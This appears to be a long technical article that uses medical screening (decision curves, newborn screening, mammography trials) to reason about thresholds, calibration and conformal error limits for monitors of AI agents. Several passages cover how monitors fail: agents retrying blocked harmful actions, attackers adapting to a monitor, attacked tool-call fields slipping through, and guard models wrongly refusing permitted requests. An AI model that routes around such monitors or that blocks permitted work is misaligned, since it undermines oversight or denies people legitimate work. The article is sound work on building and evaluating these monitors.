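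If a patient has a 5% chance of disease, a positive result raises it to 49% and a negative one lowers it to 0.6%, so the doctor treats only if the result is positive. If the chance is 60%, a negative result still leaves it at 14%. The doctor should treat this patient whatever the result, so there is no reason to test.

The same formulas apply when a monitor refers an action to a human reviewer, since the reviewer is a kind of test. The previous section assumed that the reviewer approves every harmless action. Suppose instead that a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful configuration changes also rejects 5% of harmless ones. The range in which the monitor should refer a change to the reviewer then shifts from 0.051–1.8% to 0.064–1.7%. The difference is small because wrongly rejecting a harmless configuration change costs only $5.

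### Comparing tests at a chosen threshold

In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, a way to judge whether a test or risk model would improve decisions. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that the usual statistics don't show this directly, while a full analysis of every cost is too unwieldy for routine use. Vickers and Elkin's method needs only the threshold t, the number of people tested n, and the numbers of true positives (TP) and false positives (FP):

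net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

The last fraction sets how much a false alarm counts relative to a missed case. At a threshold of 10% it is one-ninth, so nine false alarms cancel out one case found. For a monitor, it equals B/A, the harm from a false block divided by the harm from a false allow.

Doctors compare the result with two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero. A monitor with one fixed cutoff can compare poorly with these policies. The monitor in the first section catches 8 of the 10 harmful actions in every 10,000 and wrongly blocks about 100 harmless ones. The table shows its net benefit per 10,000 actions, assuming that 1 in 1,000 actions in each class is harmful.

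| Action class | Threshold (t) | This monitor | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version-controlled edit | 25% | −25 | −3,320 |
| Shared configuration | 0.23% | 7.8 | −13 |
| Confidential data sent outside | 0.01% | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Production data deleted | 0.001% | 8.0 | 9.9 |

This monitor has the same catch rate and false-block rate in every row, but it is the best of the three policies only for shared configuration. Having no monitor is better for edits, and blocking everything is better for the two most dangerous classes.

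Doctors can also use net benefit to choose between two models. *Decision curve analysis* compares two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had a larger area under the ROC curve, 0.67 against 0.61, but its predicted probabilities were somewhat inaccurate. A doctor couldn't choose a model from those two facts alone, but could by calculating net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds, because net benefit is based on the decisions each model would lead to. An operator could compare two monitors the same way at each class's threshold, and might choose a different monitor for each class.

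### Newborn screening

In many countries, laboratories test a few drops of blood from every newborn for rare disorders such as phenylketonuria. A baby with this condition can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein, so the phenylalanine builds up and damages the brain. A special diet can prevent most of the damage if it starts in the first weeks of life, but it can't repair damage already done. A false alarm means more tests and an anxious wait for the parents.

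Laboratories therefore set cutoffs that catch nearly every affected baby and accept many false alarms. According to a 2026 review, *Historical Perspectives, Classification and Diagnostic Approaches of Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, the usual first test has a sensitivity of 99.1%, but only 12.8% of its positive results are correct, or about seven false alarms for every sick baby it detects. *Development of Strategies to Decrease False Positive Results in Newborn Screening* cites an estimate of $1,500 for the first follow-up of a false alarm on two common markers. At that price, seven false alarms cost about $10,000, which is little compared with a lifetime of disability.

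Laboratories can reduce the false alarms without loosening the first cutoff by running a more specific, second-tier test when the first result is abnormal. They often run it on the same blood sample, before anyone contacts the family. The second test is too slow and expensive to run on every baby.

Hu, Yang and colleagues describe the effect of a second test on newborn screening in Zhejiang, China, in a conference abstract published in *Screening Pathways through China, the Asia Pacific Region, the World*. The first test flagged 239 of 145,444 newborns for two related disorders. The second cleared all but 15, eight of whom had one of the disorders, so the laboratory needed to alarm only 15 families instead of 239.

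The second test can take a lot of work for each case found. *The Combined Impact of CLIR Post-Analytical Tools and Second Tier Testing* reports that a Minnesota laboratory screened 142,517 newborns in 2012 and 2013, ran 1,618 second-tier tests, and found four true cases. That is about 400 extra tests per case, but the laboratory ran them on only about 1% of the babies.

Sweden's results show how well the whole system can work. *Expanded Screening of One Million Swedish Babies with R4S and CLIR* reports 311 affected infants, a sensitivity of 98.73% and a false-positive rate of 0.035%. This implies about four missed cases and 350 false alarms in a million babies. Positive results were correct 47% of the time over the whole period, with the rate rising to 58% as the laboratory added second-tier tests and better interpretation software.

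These rates correspond to a d′ of about 5.6 under the equal-width normal model, while the monitor in the first section has a d′ of 3.2. Swedish laboratories can be strict without raising many false alarms mainly because their tests separate sick babies from healthy ones well.

The second tier is easier to copy. Before interrupting a person about a deletion, a system could check whether any program has used the database in the past month. This check would be too slow to run on every action but quick enough for the few that look suspicious. Like the best second-tier tests, it also uses different information from the monitor. A second model that read the same text as the monitor would be more likely to repeat the monitor's mistakes. Either kind of check can wrongly clear a harmful action, so the error count should include its mistakes too.

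### Mammography in the United States and Europe

Radiologists recall a woman for further tests when they see something suspicious on her mammogram, or breast X-ray, but screening programs differ widely in how readily they do so. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, reports that American radiologists using 3D mammography recalled 8.3% of women and found 5.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall rate of 2.33% and 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the Netherlands. For every 1,000 examinations, the American radiologists therefore recalled about 77 women without cancer and the Dutch about 17.

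This doesn't prove that the extra American recalls are useless. The Dutch program screens women aged 50 to 75 every two years, while many American women start younger and go every year. Cancer is rarer in younger women, and tumors have less time to grow between annual visits, so American screening could find fewer cancers even if its radiologists are just as good.

The false alarms add up over repeated screenings, though. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites American data showing that over ten years of annual 3D mammograms, a woman has a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. If she is screened every two years, the chance is 35.7%.

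Radiologists within one country also differ in how strict they are. *Performance Measures*, from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a US research network, covers 165 radiologists who each read at least 1,000 3D mammograms between 2011 and 2021. Only 71.5% had a recall rate within the range experts recommend, although 94.3% of those assessed for sensitivity met the sensitivity standard.

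Van der Waal and colleagues measured what would happen if Dutch radiologists moved their cutoff. During normal work, 21 radiologists swiped on a tablet to give each examination a suspicion score between −100 and 100. The researchers collected the outcomes of 40,829 readings five years later, including any cancers that appeared within two years of examination. Individually, the radiologists had flagged 2.26% of examinations.

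If screeners flagged another 0.5% of examinations, they would find an estimated 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 examinations, or one for every 36 extra flags. If they reduced flags by the same amount, they would miss 0.27 more cancers per 1,000, or one for every 19 flags avoided. Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the current cutoff is about right because moving it would either miss many more cancers or find few extra ones.

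However, a bend in the curve doesn't determine the best cutoff without a judgment about how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. The Dutch cutoff makes sense if recalling a woman becomes worthwhile once her probability of cancer reaches a threshold somewhere between 2.8% and 5.4%. This treats a missed cancer as roughly 17 to 35 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thought it was 100 times as bad would set the threshold at about 1% and should want Dutch radiologists to recall more women. The researchers acknowledge that the choice is ultimately a policy decision. They also cite American studies that put the best recall rate at 12–14% and at 7–9%, and a reply arguing for 3–4% at one center.

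An operator could use the same method to find the trade-off between missed harms and false alarms that its own cutoff implies, by checking how many of the actions just above and just below the cutoff turn out to be harmful.

### What AI changed in the MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that tested AI as part of this kind of screening. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring below 10, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman.

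Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number in each group.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
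| Cancers found by screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than those without it, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain therefore came from better discrimination between scans with and without cancer rather than from a lower cutoff. Under the equal-width normal model, d′, which measures this discrimination, rose from about 2.8 to 3.0.

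The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it succeeded.

The radiologists also often disagreed with the AI. The AI flagged about 1% of mammograms as extra-high risk, and the researchers told the radiologists to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9%. Hernström and colleagues credit these decisions with keeping false alarms low. If the AI's flag had triggered a recall automatically, the other 61% would have had further tests too, and the table would show many more false alarms.

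### When finding more is not better

In MASAI, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening round. If so, finding them earlier could have spared some women harsher treatment. But some might have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they were real cancers that would never have harmed the patient. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), which announced a rise in detection to 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened, acknowledges that some women will have treatment for slow-growing cancers of this kind.

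Experts differ on how to interpret the extra cancers found in the MASAI trial. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes them as a sign of real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of early, non-invasive cancer, but the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three analyses was designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The panel may well be right, but the trial can't confirm it, and the sensitivity figures don't help because every cancer found counts as a success.

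Prostate cancer is the best-known example of overdiagnosis. Many older men have prostate tumors that grow so slowly that the men will die of something else first. A blood test can lead doctors to these tumors. Treating them with surgery or radiation can leave a man incontinent or impotent, so a man with a harmless tumor is better off if doctors never find it.

The treatment formula can take this into account. Suppose treatment does 5 units of harm to everyone who has it, and saves 50 units for a patient whose cancer is dangerous. If a share d of cancers is dangerous, the average benefit of treating someone with cancer is 50d − 5. Putting this into the formula gives:

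threshold = 5 / (5 + 50d − 5) = 0.1 / d

If every cancer is dangerous, the threshold is 10%. If one in five is, it rises to 50%. If only one in ten is dangerous, it reaches 100%, so treatment does no good on average even when the diagnosis is certain. A more sensitive test would then lead to more diagnoses without helping patients on average. Doctors have partly solved this problem by separating diagnosis from treatment. Many men with low-risk prostate cancer have regular checks and start treatment only if the tumor grows.

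Monitors have a similar problem when a harmful action is defined as anything unauthorized. An agent that reads a public help page without permission has broken a rule but done no damage. If most of the unauthorized actions in a class are like that, the average harm from a false allow (A) is small, and an operator who estimates it from the few that caused incidents will overestimate it. The operator should also check what a new monitor's extra catches are, because raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% is worth little if they are all harmless rule-breaking. Letting such actions run and recording them for later review would be the equivalent of regular checks.

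### How far the comparison holds

Medical screening programs and AI monitors both look for something rare, and in both, missed cases and false alarms do very unequal harm. Both can also use a test that takes few resources to decide which cases need one that takes more. They are quite different in other ways.

A recall is more like sending an action to a human reviewer than blocking it. It leads to more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, and surgery comes only after a diagnosis. Because the next test is much more accurate, a radiologist can recall a woman who probably doesn't have cancer. But a monitor's reviewer may have no more information about the action than the monitor had, and may also defer to the monitor. Sánchez describes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The Dutch recall cutoff is therefore weak guidance for when a monitor should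 send an action to a reviewer, and no guidance for when it should block one.

Van der Waal and colleagues note that a false alarm may also discourage women from coming to later screenings. Needless blocks may similarly lead users to turn a monitor off.

Medical screening differs most from AI monitoring in what happens after the first test. A tumor doesn't change its behaviour because a radiologist has spotted it, and repeated screening tends to improve detection because a missed tumor will often be larger and easier to see the next time. A monitor that misses a deletion has no later chance to stop it. An agent whose action has been blocked may also try another way to finish its task, even if it has no intention of causing harm. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful actions, and an agent makes three attempts at the same harmful result. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting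 through, the chance that at least one does is 49%. The real figure could be lower if the monitor takes the earlier blocks into account, or higher if the agent learns from them. A catch rate measured on single actions therefore can't be treated as the share of harmful outcomes prevented.

Medicine also gives weight to what the patient wants. *Decision curve analysis* defines the threshold as the lowest probability at which a decision-maker, who may be the patient, would choose to intervene. Two men with the same test result can reasonably make different choices about a biopsy if one is more afraid of cancer and the other is more afraid of the side effects of treatment. Each man bears the consequences of both errors, so it makes sense to let him choose. By the same reasoning, a user should be able to choose a lenient threshold for edits to their own drafts. But if the agent handles customers'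 medical records, the customers bear most of the harm from a false allow, so the user's preference shouldn't determine the threshold.

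## Getting a risk estimate that the threshold can use

Every threshold so far is correct only if the monitor's score is a probability. For a block threshold of 1%, about one in a hundred of the actions that score 1% must be harmful. Most monitors' scores don't meet this condition. A score of 0.9 may mean only that an action looks worse than one that scored 0.8, which is enough to rank actions or draw an ROC curve, but not to compare the score with a threshold calculated from expected losses.

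A monitor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups cases by score and averages the gap between the score and the share of cases that were harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports errors of 9.5 to 25.8 percentage points for six existing guard models on seven sets of prompts and chatbot replies. Even the smallest error is about 40 times the 0.23% threshold for shared configuration. However, results might differ for agent actions, and an average over all scores doesn't give the error near any particular threshold.

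When a model states its confidence in words or numbers, the values can also come in steps too coarse for an operator to adjust a cutoff finely. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found this with one model on competition mathematics. A measure taken from the model's internal activity gave smoother control.

### What the monitor should estimate

The score should be the probability that this action is harmful or unauthorized, given everything the monitor can see. The severity of the harm belongs in A, the loss from a false allow. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.1% probability of harm for a change to the shared configuration. That is below the 0.23% threshold, so the change should run. If the monitor triples its score to 0.3% because a broken configuration would be serious, it counts severity twice and blocks the change.

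The monitor still needs a description of what the action would do, because the effect is evidence of whether the user wants it. Users want to delete scratch files far more often than live databases, for example. The monitor doesn't need to be told how bad an error would be or where the threshold is.

The monitor does need to know who permitted what. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios that each place one operation in four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it. For example, a refund is allowed while a delegation of authority is active and forbidden after someone revokes that delegation. The amount, the recipient and all other details stay the same, so a monitor that judges by the operation alone gets half of the contexts wrong.

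Two of the eight guards tested, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, made no mistakes on the 160 test contexts. Qwen3Guard, which looks for dangerous content, allowed all 80 permitted operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A content filter has little basis for blocking a forbidden refund, because a refund contains nothing offensive.

A harder set contained 1,215 access requests from public examples of two permission systems. Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% of them correctly. Its only wrong approval let someone view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Safeguard wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests, including one from a person who wanted to see an expense she had submitted.

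Using Safeguard as a second reviewer removed the one wrong approval, but it also rejected 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. If 1 in 1,000 requests were forbidden and these rates held, the second reviewer would wrongly block about 100,000 requests for each wrong approval it prevented. At $5 per false block, that costs $500,000, about as much as one wrong deletion of production data. The estimate could be far off because it rests on a single error, but the second reviewer seems unlikely to pay for itself in a class of actions where a wrong approval costs less.

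The system blocked some operations without any judgment of their risk. When Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a structured review, 117 to 124 of its 160 replies were unusable, and the system blocked the operation each time. Forcing the replies into a fixed format made all of them usable. In one pair of runs, the fixed format raised the number of permitted operations completed from 10 to 71 out of 80, and neither version let a forbidden operation through. An operator should record an unusable reply as a failed review, because recording it as a 100% probability of harm would corrupt the calibration data.

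### What happens when the prompt states the costs

Many systems give one model the evidence and tell it how bad each error would be, then ask it for both a probability and a decision. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested this on code review in *When Policies Change Probabilities*. For each of 360 issues from Python projects, they took one AI-written patch that had passed automated tests and one that had failed them. Four reviewers (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 running in Codex) estimated the chance that each patch would fail. The reviewers also saw a "warning" or "clear" label from a separate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

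The researchers compared two prompts on 400 of the 720 patches. In one prompt, accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one were equally harmful, so the threshold was 50%. In the other, accepting a bad patch was ten times as harmful, so the threshold was about 9.1%. Everything else was identical, so the estimated probability of failure should have stayed the same, but it changed by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the reviewer.

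Much of this movement was ordinary variation between calls. In a smaller set of repeated calls, the estimates moved by 4.6 to 15.4 points even when the prompt didn't change. The new cost rule added another 2.0 to 6.8 points, though the addition for DeepSeek could have been zero. In a controlled comparison, three reviewers lowered their estimates on average under the stricter rule, which partly defeats the rule's purpose, while Grok's average hardly moved. Mistral sometimes repeated the threshold as its estimate. When the label was "clear", it did so in 37 of 80 cases under the 10:1 rule and in none of the matching cases under equal costs.

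By contrast, all four reviewers correctly lowered their estimates when the patch failure rate stated in the prompt was 10% instead of 50%.

The effect on decisions was large. In the next table, the penalty is 10 for accepting a failing patch and 1 for rejecting a good one. Each issue has one failing patch and one good one, so rejecting everything gives a penalty of 1 per issue.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's own decision under the 10:1 prompt | 10:1 rule in code, estimate from the 10:1 prompt | 10:1 rule in code, estimate from the equal-cost prompt |
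|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

All four reviewers did worse than if they had rejected every patch. GPT-5.5 did worst, although its estimates were the most accurate when the prompt didn't mention costs. Its decisions matched its stated probabilities 97% of the time, so the main fault was in the probabilities, not in how it applied the rule. Applying the same rule to estimates from the equal-cost prompt reduced every reviewer's loss, but mainly because the rule then accepted at most 2.25% of patches.

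Kudum and colleagues then built a modular pipeline. The reviewer estimated the risk without seeing any costs, a formula combined its estimate with Gemini's score, and ordinary code applied the threshold. With equal costs, this pipeline accepted 58% to 68% of patches and lost 0.69 to 0.85 per issue, better than rejecting everything. At a 10:1 cost ratio, it accepted none of the 400 test patches.

### What this means for strict thresholds

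Estimating the risk separately from the harm of each kind of mistake removed one source of error, but the reviewers still lacked the evidence they needed. Half of the patches were bad, so at 10:1 a patch should pass only if the evidence is more than ten times as common among good patches as among bad ones. The requirement for sending confidential data outside, shown in the earlier table, is nearly the same. If a monitor were no better at recognizing harmless transfers than these pipelines were at recognizing good patches, it would block every transfer, just as a fixed rule would.

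The requirement is easier to meet in classes where a harmful action does less damage. When only 1 in 1,000 configuration changes is harmful, an average change has a 0.1% risk before the monitor scores it. That is already below the 0.23% threshold for configuration changes, so the monitor only has to pick out the suspicious ones.

Patch review also differs from monitoring in ways that limit the comparison. The tests measured whether code worked, not whether anyone had authorized it or how much damage it would do. Reviewers saw a fixed patch and some surrounding code, but could not open other files or check the state of a live system. An agent's action may also depend on its earlier steps. The study also did not separate the effect of stating the costs from that of printing the threshold. It is a good reason to test a monitor for the same fault, but it can't be used to predict how many agent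 actions a modular monitor would allow.

The operator can run that test on only a few hundred actions by scoring each one under two cost statements, repeating some calls unchanged, and comparing the differences between statements with the differences between repeats. If repeated scores vary by several percentage points, a single call is too noisy for a threshold of 0.23%, whatever the prompt contains.

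### One model that weighs the stakes itself

The usual alternative is to tell one model to be stricter when more is at stake. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes such a monitor in Cursor, the coding tool whose agent erased the PocketOS database. The monitor's central instruction is to be more lenient when the security stakes are low and more cautious when they are high.

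With this design, the operator needs no catalogue of action classes and no dollar figures, and the model can detect that an ordinary-looking command is dangerous in a particular folder. Using a single small model also keeps the agent's wait short. Cursor's monitor can also open files before deciding, because a command that runs a script doesn't show what the script does. It checks the action against the user's request and explains any block, so the agent can often find a safer way to continue without interrupting anyone.

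Most of these benefits don't depend on mixing risk with cost. A model that estimated only the probability of harm could read the same files, consider the same request and write the same explanation. But an operator with no cost estimates might reasonably prefer the single model, particularly in a coding tool where most actions are easy to undo.

It is less clear how well models follow an instruction to be stricter. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer hard questions or decline, and varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. The models kept answering almost every question, and their average confidence barely changed. That steady average is compatible with the patch results, because an average can stay level while individual estimates move in both directions, as Grok's did.

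Applying the penalty outside the model also helped here, improving the scores of all ten models compared on the hardest set of questions with penalties of 10 or more. All ten still scored below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones know far more of the answers, but that doesn't show that they follow penalties any better.

The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model abstains more than the threshold stated in it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told small open models to answer only if their chance of being right was above a given level. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required level from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. An operator who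 saw only the jump to 91% might wrongly conclude that the models were following the threshold.

None of these experiments tested Cursor's monitor, which its developers adjusted using thousands of labeled examples. Those examples probably did more to set its strictness than the general instruction. The developers also ran the same cases repeatedly to look for "flapping", meaning mixed results such as six allows and four blocks, which they took as a sign of an unclear policy. The share of runs that end in a block could serve as a rough score for an allow-or-block monitor, but four blocks in ten runs wouldn't mean a 40% probability of harm.

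### Why the same score means different things

Two monitors that are equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones can still differ in criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they block an action. Dong and colleagues measured the criteria of 44 open models with a test called FlipAct. It has 1,880 questions, such as whether using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room. A rule calculates how much the tool would help, from −3 to +3, and the right answer is yes if the result is above zero. The scale is the same for every model, so their criteria can be compared.

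With extended reasoning switched off, the researchers could reliably estimate the criterion for 21 models, and 18 of those answered yes less often than the rule warranted. Two releases of the same model, Mistral-Small-24B, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so the first was biased against acting and the second toward it. Larger models within a family were usually better at distinguishing helpful actions from unhelpful ones, but size didn't determine the criterion.

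Some of the reluctance came from a preference for the word "no". The researchers reversed the question, asking for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant "go ahead". In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the preference for "no" explained nearly all of the apparent caution. A monitor with the same preference might block more often when the prompt asks "Is this action safe?" than when it asks "Should this action be blocked?"

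The criterion can also move without a change in a model's ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. Dong and colleagues shifted it by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, and then by training four models to imitate their own shifted versions. None of the four showed a significant change in that ability. A routine update to a monitor could shift its criterion by accident. An operator can't use FlipAct to predict where a monitor's criterion will fall, since FlipAct results were nearly unrelated to the models' criteria on three of four other benchmarks. The operator has to measure the criterion on the agent's own actions.

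What the monitor reads also affects its judgments. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations, some correct and some breaking one of the user's requirements. The recommendation and evidence stayed the same, but the assistant's account of its work varied from nothing to a detailed list of checks. The reviewers caught at least 99% of the errors throughout, but as the account grew, the share of correct recommendations they wrongly rejected rose from 39% to 60%. Their ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones changed little, so the extra rejections came almost entirely from a stricter criterion for acceptance.

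The effect varied greatly between models. With the longest account, Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so it did not help identify the errors.

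These figures come from a version in which the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described. Adding the name cut false rejections by 21 to 32 points in the three most affected models when the account was longest, though they still rejected more as the account grew. The evidence of an error was always easy to see, so a longer account might be more useful when errors are hidden. If an agent works for hours, the same edit could get a higher score at step 200 than at step 2 simply because more history comes with it.

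### Turning scores into probabilities

An operator can correct a monitor's scores by comparing them with what happened. This requires held-out data, meaning actions with known outcomes that nobody used to build or adjust the monitor. The operator scores these actions with the same prompt, model and history that the monitor will have in use, fits a curve that maps score to frequency of harm, and then checks the curve on another set of held-out actions.

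Kudum and colleagues used logistic calibration, which works with the logarithm of the odds, or logit. For a raw score r:

logit(corrected probability) = a + b × logit(r)

Suppose the data give a = −3 and b = 0.5. A raw score of 90% has a logit of about 2.2, so the corrected logit is −3 + 0.5 × 2.2 = −1.9, which is a probability of 13%. A raw score of 10% becomes 1.6%. If b is positive, the correction keeps the actions in the same order, so it doesn't make the monitor any better at telling them apart.

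The researchers treated any raw score below 0.1% as 0.1%, because the logit of zero is infinite. With the values above, this keeps every corrected probability at or above about 0.16%. A threshold of 0.23% would still work, but one of 0.01% would block every action.

If the operator has a second, separate signal, it can combine the two in code. Suppose a check gives a warning for 80% of harmful actions and an all-clear for 80% of harmless ones. A warning multiplies the odds of harm by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and an all-clear divides them by 4. This assumes the check doesn't repeat evidence already in the score. In 11 of 12 comparisons in the patch study, doing this calculation in code gave better probabilities than asking the reviewer to revise its own estimate.

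The test data should come from different projects or customers than the calibration data, as it did in the patch study. Otherwise, near-copies of the same action will make the curve look better than it is. Harmful actions are rare, so the operator may need to include more of them than occur naturally and then apply Elkan's correction for the base rate.

The operator should also check the scores separately for each action class. In a sample of 9,000 edits and 20 deletions, the scores could be badly wrong for every deletion and still look excellent on average.

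### A cutoff with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal risk control chooses a cutoff that limits an error rate, without requiring the scores to be probabilities. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to monitors that score a model's output as it appears and raise an alarm the first time the score crosses the cutoff. The paper's score measures safety, so the alarm sounds when the score falls below the cutoff. The same rule works for a risk score, except that the alarm sounds when the score rises above the cutoff.

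To limit false alarms, the operator starts as DreamGuard's developers did, with the highest risk score from each of n harmless runs. If a cutoff would stop k of those runs, it is acceptable when:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept. The operator picks the strictest cutoff that passes. With 199 harmless runs and ε = 5%, k can be at most 9.

The extra 1 stands for the next run. If that run comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 200. The cutoff stops it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10 / 200, or 5%.

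This guarantee is an average over all the sets of 199 runs the operator might have collected. With an unlucky set, the true false-alarm rate could be 7%. A stricter guarantee limits the rate with a stated confidence, such as 95%, and usually needs more data or a more lenient cutoff. Gao's minimum of 59 harmless cases applies to this stricter guarantee. With 59 cases and a 5% limit, the cutoff can stop two of them under the average guarantee but none under the stricter one.

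### Why limiting false alarms doesn't limit missed harm

The calculation above uses only harmless runs, so it contains no information about harmful ones. A monitor that scored runs at random would satisfy it, but would stop only about 5% of harmful runs, the same as for harmless ones.

Real monitors show a smaller version of the same gap. Schirmer and colleagues kept false alarms within the limit on two sets of harmful conversations. The monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs in one set, where its scoring model had trained on similar data, but fewer than 80% in the other. In a test on mathematical reasoning with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, a specialized scoring model caught over 90% of wrong solutions. The solving model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain, caught about half.

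An operator can limit missed harm directly by applying the rule to harmful examples. Here k is the number of harmful examples that the cutoff would miss, n is the total number of harmful examples, and the operator picks the most lenient cutoff that passes. With ten harmful examples, the operator cannot set a limit below 1 / 11, or about 9%, even if the monitor misses none. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 harmful examples. The false-block rate may be very high, because this version of the rule does not limit it.

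*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) controls a third quantity for agents that operate mobile phones, the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. To be useful, the limit on this share has to be well below the base rate of harmful actions. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, a monitor that never blocks anything already meets a limit of 1%. A limit of 0.01% would constrain the monitor, but it requires at least 9,999 labeled actions. Because the total also includes blocked actions, a monitor that blocks half of all actions can meet a 1% limit even if 2% of the executed ones are harmful.

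A single limit for all actions can also hide a high violation rate in a dangerous class. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines individual fields in an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient and the text of an email. Fields that specify a target, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of the total. An overall limit of 1% could therefore allow outsiders to have altered about 8% of target fields, if all the violations fell there. In one benchmark, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, within the 10% limit, even though every attacked target field got through.

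The remedy is to set a separate cutoff and limit for each kind of field, much like a separate threshold for each action class. This worked for targets, which had 145 to 531 calibration examples per model. Passwords and other credentials had at most 22, far too few to support a 1% limit, so the method pools the rarest kinds of field. A pooled limit can again hide a problem in one of them. An operator with 22 past deletions also has too few examples for a 1% limit and would do better to use a fixed rule.

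### When the data no longer match

All these guarantees require the calibration cases and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. New tools, new customers, a new version of the agent or an attacker who adapts to the monitor can break this condition. Consecutive actions in one task also resemble each other, so 1,000 actions from ten tasks contain much less information than 1,000 from separate tasks.

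Ordinary calibration has the same weakness. Moon used one set of trivia questions to correct models' confidence, then applied a threshold in code to the corrected confidence on a second set. This clearly beat the abstention wording at a required confidence of 50% when both sets came from the same mix of questions. It did worse than that wording at 75% when the two sets came from different datasets.

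If only the mix of cases has changed, the operator can reweight the old data. Feng and colleagues propose weighting each calibration example by its app's share of current actions divided by that app's share of the calibration data. If a banking app made up 10% of the calibration data but accounts for 30% of current actions, each of its examples counts three times. They cap the weights so that a few examples from an app that was rare in the calibration data can't dominate the estimate. Reweighting doesn't help if a new version of the agent starts using the banking app in unfamiliar ways, because the weights stay the same while the risk changes. The operator then needs labeled actions from the new agent. Until those exist, it needs a stricter cutoff or a person's approval for the classes of action where mistakes do the most harm.

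## Measuring how often a monitor errs

After setting the thresholds and calibrating the scores, an operator still needs two samples to measure how often the monitor makes each kind of mistake. A sample of ordinary traffic shows how often the monitor stops harmless actions. A sample of harmful actions shows what share of them it lets run, which is its miss rate, or 100% minus the catch rate.

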